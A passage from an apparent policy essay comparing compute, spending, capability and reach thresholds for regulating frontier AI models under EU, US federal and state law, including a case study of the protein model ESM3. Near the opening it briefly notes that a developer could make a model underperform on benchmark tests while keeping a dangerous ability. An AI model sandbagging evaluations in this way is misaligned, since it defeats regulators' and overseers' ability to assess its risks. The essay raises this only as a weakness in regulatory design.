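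Supporters also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. A benchmark threshold is easier to evade, because a developer can make a model underperform on the test while keeping the ability it is meant to detect. This argument for compute is strong for models far above the threshold but not for those just above it. With b at 0.05 in the scaling law, cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 raises the loss by only about a quarter of 1 percent. Cutting from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 raises it by more than 8 percent, which gives up most of the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute.

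A company could also get around a threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs, or by using data centres in a country with weaker rules. As partial remedies, Pistillo and colleagues discuss monitoring large runs below the threshold and adding criteria such as cost, energy use or benchmark results. Both would make the simple rule more complicated.

Finally, compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and those for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. The amount of compute that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that trend continues, 10^26 FLOP will cost $7 million in about seven years, and a fixed threshold will gradually reach smaller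 companies.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute to select models for further examination, not to determine which safety measures those models ultimately need. More generally, they propose that a crude test should trigger light or temporary duties, such as notifying a regulator, assessing risks or protecting a model from theft until its developer has examined it. Burdensome or permanent restrictions need a better test, such as an evaluation of what the model can do. If the evaluation finds little danger, the developer should be able to drop the precautions.

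Other fields use screening tests in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant at a site exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough risk assessment only if it does. Using the level this way doesn't require every site above it to be dangerous or every site below it to be safe.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, applies this idea to "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that current models lack but the next generation may have, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Leading developers expected to reach new abilities by using more compute than before. A government could therefore set the threshold just above the largest existing models and require tests of every model that crosses it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, it could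 raise the threshold for the following generation.

The essay's main argument is that without an initial filter, a law covering only models with dangerous abilities would require testing every model to find out whether the law covers it. Large companies can afford this testing much more easily than start-ups.

A compute threshold can greatly reduce the cost of testing. Pistillo and colleagues report that more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2024, while only a small number had passed 10^25. Suppose there are 200 candidate models, ten of them exceed the threshold, and a full test costs $1 million per model. Testing only those ten reduces the cost from $200 million to $10 million but leaves 190 models untested. The saving is worthwhile if those models are almost certainly harmless, but not if even a few could help to cause a catastrophe.

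The essay proposes two changes in case compute becomes less informative. Lawmakers could count the compute used for reinforcement learning and even for answering questions, or they could extend the law to any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The essay calls its own second option "a bit of a fudge". That option is also a qualitative criterion, and applying it would require testing models below the threshold.

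Existing laws follow the filter idea to different degrees. In the EU, the provider of a model above the threshold must examine the model, mitigate its risks and secure it, unless the provider rebuts the presumption that it poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler think this can still fit their approach if codes of practice vary the required measures according to test results. A law could also use several thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have required registration and benchmark tests for models with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those with more.

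### Where 10^25 and 10^26 come from

Both numbers reflect the size of the leading models at the time, and different views about whether the law should cover those models or only their successors. Neither is based on a research finding that models become dangerous at that level.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the main point of reference for the threshold. Researchers estimate that training it took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4 and a few similar models, such as Google's Gemini Ultra. This fits the EU definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced existing models. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports suggesting that EU negotiators may have lowered the threshold from an earlier figure above 10^26.

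The American threshold of 10^26 is about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and no known model had reached it by mid-2024. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Jeff Alstott of the research organisation RAND suggested a threshold of 10^26, and his colleague Jason Matheny suggested 10^27 for a duty to report training runs. Compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds equals about 20 months of growth.

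Heim and Koessler compare three ranges for the threshold by the models each would have covered in 2024. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would have covered models behind the frontier, giving a wide margin of safety but also including many harmless models. A threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 would have covered models at the frontier, which already showed some warning signs. A threshold of 10^26 or above would have covered only future models, whose abilities were hardest to predict.

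A regulator may also want to allow for improvements after pre-training. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute, according to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite. If officials are worried about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, they have reason to start looking at models trained with about 10^25.

It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let start-ups and universities build more capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them. Heim and Koessler add that better defences, or evidence that covered models are harmless, would be reasons to raise it. The threshold could instead be relative, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the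 largest existing model. It would then follow the frontier automatically, but developers could no longer be sure years ahead what the threshold would be.

### Executive Order 14110 and the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first measure to use a compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the models' parameters, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models behave dangerously. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Because of the word "mainly", a general model trained with just under 10^26 operations could be trained on all known protein sequences without meeting either threshold. The order required the Secretary of Commerce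 to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

The federal government has continued to intervene without a fixed numerical threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Developers cannot plan for unpublished criteria, which is one of the risks a fixed threshold avoids.

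The same group counts three states with laws that require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026.

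*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted law as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. The duties can therefore start before training compute passes the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes another firm's model with a little compute seems to fall outside the definition.

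SB 53 adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

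Revenue is easy to audit, but it does not show how much a company can afford to spend. A new laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and have no customers yet. SB 53 would class it as a frontier developer, but not as a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Supporters of compute thresholds list these among the main advantages of using compute, so the criteria favour a threshold of this kind. The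 department can only make recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to change the definitions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has moved closer to the California model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the version that lawmakers passed in 2025, which applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

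The amended RAISE Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. For the heavier duties, lawmakers replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and enforce it.

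| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Compute test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 with mainly biological data | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
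| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Replaced in March 2026 | Mainly models with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |

### Selecting companies instead of models

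In both state laws, a company's revenue matters only after the company has crossed the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the company itself. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

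One reason for proposing a threshold based on annual spending is that training compute is hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether to count compute from failed training runs, from generating training data with another model, and from any learning that continues while people use the model. If states decide differently, the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. A spending threshold avoids these questions, although it needs its own rules about which research counts.

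Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to change more slowly than models. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Legislators without technical training can more easily track which firms these are and how much they spend than how training methods change, so a spending threshold should need fewer updates.

A law that makes the whole company responsible can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build its own model. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, and achieve more than one large model could. Such a law also avoids disputes about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

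Legislators can get some of these benefits while keeping compute as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that applies to any company with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulates that company's activities more generally, which they call a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 similarly requires a large frontier developer's published plan to cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models.

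A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and SB 53 does the same by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Such an attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

The sample clause is not purely numerical, because it counts research that aims at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and someone has to judge whether a project has that aim. That judgement hardly matters for a company that spends $10 billion a year on such models. It matters more for one that spends $1.2 billion on AI, part of it on specialised software for medical images. Spending is also a poor measure of success. A company can spend $1 billion on mediocre models that add little to the risk,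 and the law would still cover it.

### Dangerous models from small companies

The main objection to selecting companies by size is that a small company can release a dangerous model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $1 billion paid for about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, the American compute threshold. A start-up with a budget of $150 million could train a model above that threshold and remain far below the $1 billion limit. A compute threshold would cover this model. As compute becomes cheaper, the gap between the price of such a training run and the $1 billion limit grows.

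Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. A law that covers only the largest developers might then be inadequate. They reply that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would continue to pose new or more severe risks, and governments would need to understand them first. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other models. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

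This reply justifies regulating large developers but does not justify ignoring small ones. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The objection also applies to compute thresholds, although less strongly. A start-up that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below both the EU and the American thresholds, whatever its revenue or research budget. If that model can help an amateur make a pathogen, someone has to test it to find out, because compute and dollar figures won't reveal this.

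## The case for judging capabilities and impact

Legislators regulate some models more strictly because those models could do harm on a large scale. Supporters of qualitative criteria argue that this harm depends on what a model can do and whom it affects, and that compute is only indirect evidence of either. They therefore want officials to assess capabilities and effects directly, even though this takes more work than checking a compute figure.

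Systemic risk also depends on factors that no single number can measure. Recital 110 of the AI Act, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), links systemic risk to a model's capability, reach, autonomy and access to tools, as well as how it is released and whether its safeguards can be removed. For example, two models could have the same compute and test scores but pose different risks because only one has published parameters. Anyone can download that model, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests and keep it permanently. The other runs only on its developer's servers, where staff can spot misuse and close accounts.

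Whether a model is openly released matters little if it can't do anything dangerous, and a great deal if it can. A scoring rule that added ten points for open release would be wrong in one of these cases. Legislators could write a formula that multiplies the factors, but they would have to fix the weights before seeing the models. An official can assess how the factors combine in each model.

Hacker and colleagues extend the argument beyond individual models by describing four ways systemic risk can arise. One model may underlie hundreds of products, so a single fault spreads to all of them. Several models may fail together because their developers used similar data. A social media platform may amplify what a model produces, or a police force or bank may build a model into its decisions. Regulators can learn almost nothing about these risks from training compute. But an official who designates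 models one at a time would also struggle with some of them. For example, if five ordinary models share a flaw, the official has no obvious reason to single out one.

People who want to judge outcomes also disagree about which outcome to judge, and their tests can give opposite answers for the same model.

| Test | Question about the model | When the model leaves the regulated class | What the test tends to miss |
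|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Is it close to the most advanced models? | When other models move far enough ahead | Dangerous models behind the frontier |
| Dangerous capability | Can it do a specified harmful thing? | When the regulator changes the threshold | Dangers that nobody listed in advance |
| Reach | How many people use it? | When enough users leave | Capable models with few users |

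### Capability relative to the frontier

Definitions of the frontier differ in how close a model must be to the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, includes general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art. The AI Act is stricter and requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced models. The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023 defined frontier models as only those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models.

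Suppose the best models solve 40 percent of a set of hard tasks in January 2026 and 70 percent in January 2027. A new model that solves 55 percent in January 2027 meets neither the Forum's definition nor the AI Act's, but it is less than a year behind, because the leading models passed 55 percent during the previous twelve months. A regulator can measure this lag by looking up when a leading model first reached the same score. The lag may differ between tasks, since a model can be three months behind in programming and two years behind in biology.

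Relative definitions focus a regulator on the most capable models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, so the regulator doesn't need a complete list of dangers. They also keep the group of regulated models fairly small as the technology improves, which suits an authority with a limited staff.

The drawback, as Hacker and colleagues describe, is that the target moves, so a model can lose its status because its competitors improved. Brundage and colleagues' one-year margin only delays this. Losing status this way is acceptable for their purpose, which is deciding where to send scarce auditors. It is harder to defend as a reason for ending safety duties, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is no safer after a rival releases a better one.

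### Dangerous capabilities

A regulator can avoid the moving target by naming the ability that causes concern. Many developers already do this in safety frameworks, which set out in advance what would lead them to test a model further or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares different kinds of threshold. A capability threshold names a model ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold instead limits the estimated probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour.

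The Forum thinks risk thresholds relate most directly to what society cares about, but are too hard to use at present. Aviation regulators have decades of accident data and understand how aircraft fail, while nobody has comparable data for AI. An outcome-based threshold is a middle option. The developer describes an intolerable outcome and the ways an attacker might cause it, then tests whether the model would make any of them possible.

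Capability thresholds are now the most common kind in company frameworks. This shows that developers find them workable for their own decisions, although the Forum represents those developers and has an interest in presenting their frameworks favorably. A company that uses its own threshold also chooses the test and decides whether the model has passed it. A law would have to assign at least some of that work to someone else, and the result would depend on how reliable the tests are.

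As more models gain a dangerous ability, a capability threshold covers all of them, while a relative definition may still cover only the leading few. If two models can guide an amateur through making a pathogen this year and fifty can do so in three years, the capability threshold would cover all fifty. It would include a dangerous model from a small start-up, which thresholds based on compute or spending can miss. But it would also place heavy duties on many small developers when the ability had already become too widespread for any one of them to contain.

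### ESM3 as a test case

Specialised biological models are a good test of the argument because they can be powerful in a dangerous field while using far less compute than leading language models. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, designs proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 represents the chain, the shape and the function as three series of tokens. During training, it learns to predict tokens that have been hidden. A user can then supply part of a protein's description, and ESM3 fills in the rest.

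In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58 percent identical to that of the closest known one. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a ninth of the EU threshold.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the AI Act does not effectively regulate ESM3 now but should. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

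Small improvements at several steps can together greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 50 percent chance at each of seven independent steps has a 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent, chance of completing all seven. Raising four of the steps to 60 percent roughly doubles that chance, to 0.5^3 × 0.6^4, or about 1.6 percent. The real probabilities are unknown. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

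Their argument also mixes up two versions of the model. They concentrate on the smallest one, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it, and they give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure belongs to the largest version, as Biohub's *ESM3* page confirms. Hayes and colleagues list at most 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP for models with 1.4 billion parameters, and the usual formula gives the same result for the 320 billion tokens they report:

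6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is about one thirty-seventh of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

The developers also removed 10.6 million sequences from the downloadable version's training data because they resembled proteins from viruses or from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins. They then tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations. For viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for a similar model without the filter. For other proteins, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.45 and 0.46. A skilled user might restore some of the missing ability with further training.

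The largest version of ESM3 passes 10^23 FLOP and is more capable, but EvolutionaryScale offers it only through an online service with safety filters. No version therefore combines free access with 10^24 FLOP. ESMC 6B, a newer protein model, comes closer. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* page offers its 6 billion parameters for download, and AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* page gives its training compute as 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP.

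### Is a protein model general-purpose?

The main legal problem with designating ESM3 is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. If ESM3 is too specialised to count as one, the Commission cannot designate it, however dangerous it may be, and training it with more compute would not change that.

Qureshi and colleagues reasonably argue that ESM3 is general within biology. It can create new proteins, predict their shapes, find sequences that fold into a given shape and describe what a protein does. Other software can build on its results. Recital 98 of the Act also suggests that a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which the data supplies the right answers. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has at least a billion parameters.

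The Commission takes a narrower view in its guidelines. It looks for the ability to generate language because this ability lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. "Language" here almost certainly means human language, although researchers often speak of a language of proteins. The Commission also lists models of weather or physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose.

The narrower view seems better. All of ESM3's tasks consist of completing the description of a protein. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that predicts rain, wind and storms would be general-purpose too. The parameter count in Recital 98 is also too broad, because it would include almost any large self-supervised model. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII supports Qureshi and colleagues' argument less than it first seems to, since it could refer to a language model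 that also reads genetic code.

The question is still legally open because the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. But to designate ESM3, the Commission would have to depart from its own published interpretation of the law and might have to defend the decision in court. It would also have to show that excellence at protein design is equivalent to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

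Qureshi and colleagues suggest the Commission could revise its guidelines to cover models that perform many tasks within one field. They also suggest legislators could allow the Commission to designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The legislative change would be slower but more secure, because it would not depend on a broad reading of the word "general".

A numerical threshold could also cover some of these models. The revoked American executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar rule would cover ESMC 6B and the largest ESM3 model, but not the smallest ESM3 model. ESM3 is therefore good evidence that a single compute threshold for every field is too crude. It is weaker evidence for relying on officials' judgement, because officials can weigh a model's dangers only if the law lets them consider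 that model.

### Impact through reach

A model can also matter because many people use it, even if its abilities are ordinary. The European Commission describes the models subject to extra duties as the "most advanced or most impactful" ones. In a Q&A, it adds that models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks). These statements suggest that the Commission thinks it can designate a widely used model that lacks frontier capabilities, but they do not settle the dispute over the Act's definition of systemic risk.

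Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, explain how reach can create a risk of its own. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study as one of six by outside experts, whose views are not necessarily the Commission's. The study focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot may slant its answers to political questions, repeat stereotypes or favour American customs, and each conversation may have only a slight effect. If one user in 500 changes their mind about a referendum, a model with 20,000 users changes 40 minds and a model with 20 million changes 40,000.

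Röttger and colleagues consider these harms less severe than those from frontier capabilities, and they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they believe these harms are almost certainly happening already in normal use, whereas experts still disagree about how likely the catastrophic harms are.

### How the reach study would count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This excludes people who only read an article that a chatbot wrote. Including indirect exposure would put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models, so the measure would no longer distinguish between those models.

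Every month, companies that offer access to a model would report three figures for it:

- registered users of websites and apps that run the model;
- unique internet addresses, for services that do not require registration;
- users of its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends requests to the model.

Each figure would include only people who sent more than a set number of requests, so that someone who tried the model once would not count. The regulator would then add up the figures reported for each model.

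People who use a model through other companies' products are the hardest users to count. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 2 million users in the EU, and 5,000 customers use the same model through its API. One of these customers is a travel company whose app lets 1.5 million people chat with the model. The developer can see the travel company only as a single API user. Under the proposal, the travel company reports its 1.5 million users, which brings the total to about 3.5 million.

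This method counts some people twice. If 500,000 people use both the chatbot and the travel app, the true figure is about 3 million, and the total is roughly 17 percent too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall. That may be optimistic for a model behind many popular apps, but the error would matter only for models close to the threshold. Exempting small companies causes an undercount. If a thousand apps with 900 users each did not have to report, the total would leave out 900,000 people.

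Under the paper's proposal, companies would probably start reporting at some thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. The paper can't give exact figures because nobody has collected the data, so it suggests requiring reports for several months before setting the thresholds. It rejects download counts and web searches as substitutes because they measure popularity, not use. Surveys would not work well either, since people usually know a product's name but not which version of a model it runs on.

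The proposal uses "provider" for any company that gives people access to a model, while the AI Act generally uses the word for the model's developer. The travel company would therefore have to file monthly reports about a model it did not make. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand this.

A user count is also a poor measure of how much depends on a model. If 300 hospital employees use a model to decide which of 200,000 patients to treat first, its reach by that count is 300. Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude such critical uses from their study, so an official would have to consider them separately. These uses are among those that most worry Hacker and colleagues.

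The duties that follow from classification also do not match the risks that come from a model's reach. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, names four specific systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues object that discrimination and false information are not on this list, although providers may still have to consider them under a more general step. Duties such as protecting a model's parameters from theft do not reduce its political bias. Designating a popular model with ordinary capabilities would therefore achieve little unless the Commission also made sure that its provider addressed bias.

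### Reach is known only after release

A common objection to using reach as a criterion is that it can't be measured early enough. A developer has no users to count while training a model, and by the time the model has millions, some of the harm has already happened.

Supporters can reply that this kind of harm builds up slowly. If a model passes the threshold four months after release and stays in use for two years, the duties still cover five-sixths of that time. Legislators also accepted, in Recital 111 of the AI Act, that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Reach is also often predictable. A company that puts a new model into an app with 50 million users knows the model will be widely used from its first day. A regulator who counts each model's users separately should take this into account, or the count will restart from zero with every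 replacement.

Measuring a model's reach doesn't help if the model could contribute to a catastrophe in its first week, or if its developer publishes the parameters and cannot take them back. In those cases, a regulator needs a capability test or a compute threshold before release. Reach works better as an additional reason to regulate a model than as the only one.

### The objection from discretion

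A broad list of criteria also gives officials wide discretion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says it is unclear what, apart from the number of business users and parameters, would lead the Commission to find high-impact capabilities. Even the parameter criterion is unclear, because Annex XIII gives no cut-off for it. Hacker and colleagues report that other scholars fear uneven and politically influenced designations. A government could use this discretion to burden a foreign company or spare a domestic one, and give a plausible reason for either decision.

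One reply is that setting numerical thresholds involves discretion too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP as its guide for identifying general-purpose models, then raised it to 10^23 after a public consultation. The Commission acknowledged that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It also excluded protein models as a group by adding the language requirement, without deciding whether any of them was dangerous.

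This reply is only partly convincing. The Commission has more room for favouritism when it designates a model than when it chooses a number, because a designation is a decision about a particular company, while a number is chosen in public and applies to every company. The Commission must give reasons and can be challenged in court, which limits this risk, but a judge will find it hard to call a decision wrong if the law does not specify how much each criterion counts.

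A better reply is that officials can settle many of the questions beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about companies, whose safety decisions may become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. The Commission could likewise publish which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and how many users it considers a large number. Officials would still have to judge whether a given model met these criteria, but companies would know the criteria beforehand.

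The objection about discretion is therefore much stronger against Annex XIII as it stands than against capability criteria in general. Publishing more detail has a drawback, though, because a closed list would omit dangers nobody had foreseen. The Commission would need to keep some power to act on unlisted dangers, and its reasons would matter most in those cases because companies would have had no warning.

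## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

Compute thresholds are based on the claim that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which Heim and Koessler defended in 2024. Since then, developers have found several ways to improve models without adding much training compute, so some strong models fall below the threshold. Training budgets have also grown, so a threshold that once identified frontier models now covers many models behind the frontier.

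Legislators who want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should worry most about strong models below the compute threshold. They should worry more about weak models above it if they want to cover the most advanced models of the day, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress, such as a better network design or training procedure, lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, cites a 2024 study that estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Over three years, that would be a factor of between 8 and 216.

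Other estimates are higher but less reliable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers placed models on a common capability scale and looked for those that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell by a median of about ten times a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400 times. They had little data and consider this method quite unreliable.

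Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines individual innovations and finds that the most important ones help more as compute grows. By its extrapolation, two of these could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind most language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, efficiency gains measured on the largest training runs overstate what developers below the threshold can do.

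Leading developers also use better algorithms, so algorithmic progress doesn't by itself change which models lead. It mainly changes what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, described three problems with compute counts in a 2025 article. Some operations add much more capability than others, some are left out of the count, and a finished model's abilities also depend on its tools and on how much computation it uses to answer. Epoch AI wrote the article with contributors to a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the question because it trains models that the thresholds cover.

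Distillation is the clearest case of uncounted compute. It trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Meta later used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models.

Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A student with 20 billion parameters learns from it on 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes

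6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The teacher has to process the same tokens, at two operations per parameter, which takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Adding the teacher's own training would raise it to about 4.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI says current policies typically count only the student's run, which in this example is about an eighth of the threshold.

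Rules also differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The AI Act counts it, but the revoked American executive order did not. GPT-4o, a stronger model than Microsoft's phi-4, generated phi-4's synthetic data, which took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training budget. Epoch AI finds that current rules ignore the compute for reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

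A student model that mainly imitates its teacher usually remains weaker than the teacher. So if the teacher is above the threshold, regulators have some warning of what the student may be able to do. That warning is less useful if the developer publishes the student's parameters but keeps the teacher on its own servers, where it can monitor users.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. The EU and California count the compute used in this training but give each operation the same weight as one in pre-training.

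Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

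OpenAI has not confirmed these details. The comparison also mixes two causes, because o1-high had more training and also uses more computation on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides better evidence because its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That increase in compute is small compared with the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds.

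Some strong models probably fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In its list of large models, Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less compute than that to train.

Epoch AI's article reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four to five times a year. That pace could not last long. If reasoning training starts at 10 percent of pre-training compute, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that reasoning training can grow only about as fast as developers' total compute budgets. By then, reasoning training adds noticeably to a model's total training compute. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, half of it used for reasoning training, will probably be more capable than one that used the same amount almost entirely for pre-training,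 as was usual when EU legislators chose that threshold.

### Extra computation at the time of use

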